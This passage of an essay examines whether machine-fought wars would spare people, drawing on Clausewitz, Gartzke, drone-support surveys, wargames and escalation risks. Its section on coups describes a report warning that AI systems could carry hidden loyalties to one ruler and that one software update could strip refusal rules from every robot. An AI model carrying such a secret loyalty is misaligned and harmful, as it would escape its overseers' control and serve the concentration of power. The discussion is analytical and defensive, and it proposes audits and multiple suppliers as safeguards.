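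Since 1999, marksmen in US Coast Guard helicopters have stopped smugglers' speedboats by shooting out the engines. They signal the boat to stop, then fire warning shots, and aim at the engine only if the boat keeps going. This is close to Canning's idea of a mobility kill, and it works with people on board. But the conditions are favourable, because smugglers seldom shoot back, the engine is some distance from the crew, and a ship is usually on its way to pick up the crew. A warship's engine is deep inside the hull, and its sailors would defend the ship.

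On land, disarming a force by non-lethal means is most promising against surrounded infantry. They can't replace lost weapons or get much food, and soldiers are usually close enough to take them into custody. A machine with a loudspeaker can offer them the chance to surrender without putting a negotiator at risk. The offer would still need a credible threat of attack behind it, so this method can reduce deaths but isn't a non-lethal way to fight.

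Disarming looks least workable against infantry who are well supplied, dug in and supported by their own drones. They have cover from a heat beam and can shoot at whatever carries it. If they put down their rifles, their own side may kill them. Cities are also a poor setting, because many of the people a machine confronted would be civilians, whom it is not allowed to attack even with heat or light.

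To use non-lethal means, a government also has to want to take prisoners. In September 2025, the US military began using air strikes to kill people on suspected smuggling boats, although the Coast Guard had been stopping such boats and arresting their crews for more than 25 years.

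## Whether wars fought by machines would spare people

Suppose two countries fight with armies made only of machines. No soldier is in danger, software makes every decision to attack, and the machines attack only other machines. All three removals would then be complete, but people might still die, depending on what happens after one side has lost its machines.

### Why the losing side would yield

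The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described war as an act of force to make an enemy do our will. As Clausewitz, in *On War*, explains it, force works roughly like this:

1. An enemy gives in when his position is worse than the sacrifice we demand of him.
2. His position must not look temporary, or he will hold out and wait for it to improve.
3. The worst position for him is to be "completely disarmed".
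4. We therefore have to disarm him, or make him expect that we will.

Destroying the enemy's forces does not always end the war. Clausewitz argues that the victor also has to take the country, because it could raise new forces, and has to break the enemy's will.

Losing an army of robots puts a country in a less desperate position than losing an army of people. A country needs many years to replace 100,000 dead soldiers, but it can replace 100,000 robots as fast as its factories can build them, and their loss causes no grief. The losing government should worry about what the winner's machines could do next to its undefended people. So even if nobody dies in the war, the surrender may still depend on a threat to kill people.

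A defeated enemy would have less reason to surrender if everyone knew that a country's machines would never harm people. This is a problem for Canning's proposal that machines should attack only weapons. The winner might still force a surrender by cutting off the electricity or occupying the ports, but occupation would probably require soldiers, since the robots in Ukraine cannot yet hold a town without them.

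What the winner wants also matters. In *Blood and robots* (2019), Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, distinguishes conquest from coercion. He gives the example of a mugger, who needs his victim's cooperation if he demands the money but not if he knocks the victim out and takes it. An army of machines could conquer an uninhabited island without anyone's consent. But if the dispute is about the enemy's policies, the enemy's leaders have to agree to change them, and they can refuse even after losing every robot they own.

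### Why attacks may move on to people

Gartzke thinks that leaders would refuse whenever the dispute was important enough to them. He starts from the theory that countries fight when they disagree about how a war would turn out:

1. A war can settle such a disagreement by showing how capable each side is and how much it is willing to suffer.
2. A battle between robots shows whose robots are better, but shows little about willingness to suffer, because armies use robots to avoid suffering.
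3. The loser may even suspect that the winner cannot tolerate deaths, since it chose to fight with machines.
4. The loser can therefore try to win by killing the winner's people, and the winner can try to force a surrender by killing the loser's.

His best historical example is the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Britain and the United States invested in heavy bombers partly to avoid another war in the trenches, and planned to destroy military and industrial targets. When their crews could not hit these targets reliably and the enemy did not give in, both countries turned to bombing whole cities and killed huge numbers of civilians.

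Today's weapons are far more accurate, so one of the reasons for that change no longer applies. Killing civilians is also an unreliable way to make a country surrender. Gartzke points out that Japan fought on after losing most of its industry and gave in only after two atomic bombs. But the Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two bombings, and historians disagree about whether the bombs or the declaration mattered more. In 1991, weeks of bombing did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait. The coalition then drove his army out with a ground attack, a conquest that did not require attacks on civilians.

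Leaders may attack civilians even when doing so is unlikely to work. Russia has bombed Ukrainian cities throughout the war, although it had plenty of Ukrainian soldiers to fight at the front. If there were no soldiers on the battlefield, leaders would have one more reason to attack civilians.

The first attacks on people might well be lawful. Soldiers who operate robots remotely are lawful targets wherever they work, and a factory that builds combat robots is a military objective. An attacker may not target the civilians who work there, but the rule of proportionality can allow an attack that kills some of them. In a war fought by machines, control centres and factories would be among the most valuable targets, and many of them would be in or near cities.

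Two governments that agreed in advance to accept the result of a battle between robots might not keep the agreement. Gartzke discusses a *Star Trek* episode in which two planets fight by computer simulation and then execute the people the computer lists as dead. He argues that such an agreement would not last, because each planet would gain by cheating and nobody could enforce the rules. If two governments could agree on rules that more or less determined the winner, they could also agree on the outcome and skip the battle.

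Gartzke allows that a loser might accept defeat when little is at stake. A war of machines is therefore most likely to spare people in a dispute over something like a fishing ground, for which neither country would have sacrificed many soldiers. It is least likely to spare them when a country is fighting for its survival.

### When only one side has machines

In a more likely war, only one side can keep its people out of danger. Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that this weakens the moral case for killing enemy soldiers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

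1. Most soldiers are not to blame for the war they fight in, so guilt cannot explain why the enemy may kill them.
2. Soldiers may kill each other because each threatens the other, which makes the killing a form of self-defence.
3. Soldiers who face no risk are not defending themselves.
4. A side that fights without risk therefore needs a different justification, closer to the one police have, and police may use force only against people who have done something to warrant it.

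A government has good reason to protect its soldiers, and in Strawser's view it has a duty to. But the better it protects them, the weaker its justification for killing enemy soldiers.

The second step is too narrow, because people may also kill in defence of others. If enemy artillery is shelling a town, a drone pilot thousands of miles away may destroy the guns and kill their crew to protect the residents, even though she is safe herself. Kahn's argument is much stronger when the enemy threatens only machines. A government that sends robots into another country and kills the people who shoot at the robots cannot claim to be defending anyone, unless those people also threaten other people.

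Replacing soldiers with machines may also endanger the civilians of the country that does it. Gartzke argues that insurgents with no soldiers to attack have to give up or fight somewhere else. He expects more attacks, including terrorism, on the stronger country's leaders, allies and population. In 1993, a Somali warlord's forces killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu, and President Clinton decided to withdraw. If the United States had sent only robots, the warlord's forces could have inflicted similar losses only by finding other Americans to kill.

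This is a prediction. Many weaker groups would lack the means to attack a distant country or would decide not to, and Gartzke himself expects some to concede without a fight. But a government that counts only its own soldiers' deaths will overestimate how much safer robots have made its people.

### Whether cheaper war means more war

Even if each war killed fewer people, there might be more wars. Heller, who rejects most objections to autonomous weapons, considers this the most persuasive one. He thinks democracies will almost certainly go to war more readily when fewer of their soldiers are likely to die. He adds that voters dislike killing foreign civilians, so weapons that spared civilians would also make war easier to start.

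Heller still doubts that this justifies a ban. A ban would deter leaders by keeping soldiers in danger, and if deterrence failed, soldiers would die, not leaders. It would also apply to countries defending themselves, such as Ukraine. The same reasoning would condemn high-altitude bombers, long-range rockets and even sniper rifles, since these also protect the people who use them.

These are good reasons not to single out autonomous weapons, because the objection is to taking soldiers out of danger, which remote control also does. They do not make the extra wars less harmful. If a war fought by machines killed a fifth as many people as one fought by soldiers, wars would have to become more than five times as common before total deaths rose. Nobody has a good estimate of how many fewer people such a war would kill or how much more common wars would become.

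Wars with smaller losses might also last longer. Suppose a government keeps fighting as long as its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds what it would lose by going on. With a 10% chance of winning something worth 100 units, it would stop if it would lose 20 units by going on but continue if it would lose 5. Gartzke likewise expects wars to become more frequent but less decisive.

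The evidence on public opinion suggests a modest effect at most. In early 2015, Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a study for the US Army War College, tested whether Americans support military action more readily when it involves drones:

1. They recruited over 3,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.
2. Each participant read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories combined three kinds of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) with four goals: fighting terrorists, restraining a foreign government, stopping mass killings, and protecting a government from being overthrown.
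3. Participants estimated how many American troops would die, and said whether they approved of the attack on a four-point scale.

People predicted the fewest deaths from drone strikes and the most from ground attacks. They also approved of drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four goals, and more than strikes by piloted aircraft for every goal except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. Replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as women's and men's support differed. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could turn an almost evenly divided public in favor of a war, but would seldom make an unpopular war popular.

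Later experiments cast doubt on even this small effect. Leaders may choose drones because a place is especially dangerous for troops, so people who read about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict from those who read about a ground attack. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) reports three new versions of the experiment in which participants learned that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for the two no longer differed.

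None of this shows what leaders will do. They can order a drone strike without asking the public, and many people may never hear about it. As Olsthoorn observed of Pakistan and Yemen, governments have already used drones in places where they would not have sent pilots. This probably supports the claim that safer weapons lead to more attacks better than the surveys do, though an occasional strike is far short of a war.

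### What governments do when they lose a machine

Drones might also stop a crisis from growing into a war. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

To test whether the crew made the difference, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran the same wargame seven times with 28 people who had military experience. Teams of three to five played American military planners. In the scenario, an invented country, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory, and the wreckage had fallen inside Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a piloted aircraft whose four crew members had all died. Each team had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

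| What the team proposed or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| A military mission to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| A need to weaken Katunia's ability to attack | 0 | 3 |
| Fear that retaliation would escalate the conflict | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

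The teams that lost a drone preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force. One officer's team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator."

Seven games is a small number, but the result is unlikely to be a coincidence. If three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

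The games have clear limits. All the players were on the American side and nobody played Katunia, so the games could not show how a crisis develops after the first response. Elected leaders might also worry more about public opinion than officers do. Lin-Greenberg notes that repeated losses could wear down a government's restraint. In another wargame, he found that players were readier to shoot down an aircraft when it was a drone. So drones may make clashes more common but less dangerous. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg writes in a later book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder".

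His result also concerns only governments that lose a machine. If an autonomous weapon kills enemy soldiers by mistake, its lack of a crew gives their government no reason to be calmer.

### Machines that react faster than commanders

The teams in Lin-Greenberg's games had half an hour to discuss their response. Weapons that respond on their own could take that time away.

Suppose two countries each line their border with autonomous launchers that fire back at whatever fires on them. One launcher mistakes a flock of birds for a drone and shoots, and a few shells land across the border. The launchers there fire back, and the two sides keep trading fire. If each reply takes five seconds and a commander needs five minutes to find out what is happening, 60 salvos will have crossed the border before she can decide anything. Neither government has chosen to fight, even though each machine has followed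 its instructions. Worse, both governments now have dead soldiers and may not believe that the exchange began with an error.

There is little evidence on how likely this is. Hiebert's 2026 commentary, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, warns that without shared rules, accidents and miscalculations will probably cause such a spiral, but it gives no evidence for this. In a wargame published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game about an imagined future war can show that this might happen, but not how often it would.

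Human hesitation has mattered in at least one case. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. An automatic response system would have treated the report as real unless someone had programmed it to allow for false alarms.

Armies can reduce the danger without giving up fast defences. A gun that shoots down incoming shells has to react within seconds, but it does not have to attack the launcher that fired them. If machines may only intercept and a human has to approve any strike across the border, the false alarm in the example wastes some ammunition and perhaps drops some fragments on the other side. However, waiting for approval gives the enemy's launchers time to move or fire again. A government that expects a surprise attack may find that risk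 unacceptable, particularly if it thinks its rival's launchers are already set to fire automatically.

### Soldiers who refuse to fire

Rulers who want to shoot protesters or overthrow a constitution need other people to do it, and those people can restrain them only if enough refuse at once. In August 1991, members of the Soviet security service's Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against demonstrators. The Chinese government imprisoned him and found other commanders, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

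*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. The report warns that leaders could have AI systems loyal only to them, that someone could hide a secret loyalty inside a system others trust, and that a few people could gain sole access to the most powerful AI. It focuses mainly on AI that is better than top human experts at things like strategy and weapons development, and argues that an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy.

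Much simpler machines could weaken the restraint too. Suppose a ruler needs 10,000 soldiers to clear the squares of a capital. They will come from all over the country, and some will have relatives in the crowd. If 1,000 armed robots could do the same job and one operator could control ten of them, the ruler would need only 100 operators and could choose them for their loyalty. The robots would not have to select their own targets. The restraint depends on how many people have to agree, so both remote control and autonomy can weaken it, though autonomy can reduce that number further.

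Each robot in Ukraine now depends on several people, and a ruler's mechanics could refuse to work, just as soldiers can refuse to shoot. But fewer mechanics might refuse, because changing a battery is probably easier than shooting at a crowd. Gartzke also argues that democracy spread partly because large populations became hard to coerce and easier to govern by consent. Machines that made repression easy would give rulers less reason to seek consent. He calls this idea "highly speculative".

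Hiebert reports that researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests since 2022. They suggest that China is automating its forces partly because its leaders do not trust their commanders, more than half of whom have lost their posts in purges since 2022. The researchers are inferring this motive, and Chinese leaders also have ordinary military reasons to want the same machines.

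### Machines built to refuse

Engineers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders, and these might refuse more reliably than people do. Soldiers often obey criminal orders out of fear or habit, but a machine would not fear punishment. If every robot in an army had the same rule against firing on unarmed crowds, a ruler could not simply replace one robot with a more obedient one, as the Chinese government replaced General Xu.

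That uniformity is also a weakness. To change 10,000 soldiers' minds, a ruler has to persuade or frighten many of them, but one software update could remove the rule from 10,000 robots overnight. The robots would also have to recognise unlawful orders. An order to shoot at a peaceful crowd is a fairly clear case if the robot can detect that the crowd is peaceful. In a coup, however, two people may each claim to be the lawful president, and a robot could help the coup by obeying the wrong one.

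Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. With several suppliers, a ruler would have to corrupt more than one system. Audits could also check that the rule against firing on crowds was still in place, as long as the auditors did not answer to the ruler.

Governments have an understandable reason to resist such rules, since a weapon that can refuse orders might refuse one by mistake during a battle. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 already requires agencies to prevent companies from blocking the use of military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could presumably still build in a refusal that the government approved, but the safeguard would then depend on the consent of the government it was meant to restrain.

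A legislature could instead write the safeguard into law by requiring people from several separate units to approve any use of armed machines inside the country. This would slow the response to a terrorist attack, perhaps by minutes, but a ruler who wanted to fire on his own people would again need many of them to help.
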